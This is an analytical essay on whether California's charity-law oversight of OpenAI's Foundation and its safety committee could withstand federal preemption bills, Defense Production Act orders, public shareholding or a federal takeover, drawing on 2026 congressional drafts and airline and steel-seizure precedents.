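Two federal drafts in 2026 again proposed to preempt state AI laws. In June, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in return, barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In September, Senate negotiators drafted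 a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, the leading proposals left states more room to regulate. Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three major frontier AI bills, including a revised version of Trahan's, would override stronger state laws. None had passed. Preemption is a serious possibility over the next several years, but it was less imminent at the end of 2026 than it had seemed in the summer.

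### Is charity law safer than AI law?

Supporters of using charity law can argue that it is harder to preempt than a law such as SB 53, which explicitly regulates AI models. The Supervision Act applies to food banks and museums as well as OpenAI's Foundation, and Congress has no obvious reason to stop states from supervising charities. Courts are also reluctant to conclude that Congress meant to displace a traditional state power unless it clearly said so.

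The argument is strong against the June draft, because a law about charities does not target the development of AI models, whereas SB 53 clearly does. But the argument depends heavily on the word "targeting". If Congress instead forbade states to enforce any law "relating to" AI development, charity law would be much less secure.

State attorneys general faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to use ordinary consumer protection laws to police misleading airline advertisements. Federal law barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that this bar covered the attorneys general's rules on fare advertising, even though the underlying laws applied to every business.

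A later airline case, *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), is more encouraging. Members of a frequent flyer program sued when the airline made their miles less valuable. The Supreme Court rejected their consumer protection claims but let them sue for breach of contract, because the airline had made the promise itself. California could likewise argue that it was only enforcing OpenAI's own promise.

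The comparison is imperfect because American Airlines made its promise to customers to win their business, while OpenAI made its promises to a government that could have sued it, so a judge might regard the memorandum as regulation in the form of a contract. This objection has some force for the safety conditions, which the state could not have imposed without OpenAI's agreement, but much less for the promise that the Foundation's directors will serve the mission, which charity law already required.

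The protection charity law gives the conditions therefore depends on what the state orders. An order to train directors or publish a report concerns the management of a charity, and would probably remain enforceable under almost any AI bill. An order to withhold a particular model looks much more like AI regulation. If a federal agency had reviewed that model and allowed its release, OpenAI could argue that the state was obstructing a federal decision.

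Federal preemption would threaten the safety committee's power less than the state's ability to enforce it. Federal permission to release a model does not require a company to release it, and companies often decline to sell products they could legally sell. The committee could therefore still block a release even if Congress preempted every state AI law. But if the company ignored the committee and the Foundation did nothing, the attorney general might no longer be able to intervene.

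Congress could settle most of this with one sentence stating that a federal AI law does not affect state laws on charities, trusts and corporate governance. Bonta and Jennings should ask for that sentence in any bill that preempts state law. It would not protect SB 53, or California's public nuisance claim over the Hugging Face incident, but Congress would give up very little by including it because it would affect few labs besides OpenAI.

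### If Washington took over the lab

The federal government could also take control of OpenAI's technology without addressing state law. The mildest way would be an order under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts ahead of other work. The Defense Department threatened to use this law against Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude.

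Companies that comply with such an order are not liable for resulting damages or penalties. If the order lawfully required OpenAI to supply a model to the military, the safety committee could not prevent delivery and an attorney general could not punish OpenAI for it. The conditions would still apply to everything the order did not cover. It is much less certain that the president could use the law to make a lab build a model it did not want to build.

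The government might instead become a shareholder. The Associated Press reported that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a plan for the public to own half of companies such as OpenAI, and that Trump had spoken favorably of giving the public a stake in AI's growth. Nonvoting shares would leave the Foundation in control. But if the government held half of all votes, it would need only another 17% of votes to remove a director under the two-thirds rule. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, unless Congress changed that too.

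A full federal takeover of a lab would end the conditions in practice. In 2008, the government placed the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a federal conservator, which by law took over the powers of their directors and stockholders. A similar law for AI labs would transfer the Foundation's Class N rights to a federal agency. The agency would owe no duty to the Foundation's mission, and states generally cannot direct a federal agency's work.

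The Foundation could demand compensation for its shares, and the attorneys general would supervise how it spent the money. They would then oversee a very rich charity with no control over AI. OpenAI proposed roughly this arrangement in December 2024.

A federal takeover of a lab does not look likely soon. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the main frontier AI bills of late 2026 would regulate the labs rather than seize them. If Congress decided to take over a lab, no wording in a state agreement could prevent it. The federal statute itself would have to require the new managers to keep an independent committee with the power to stop a release.
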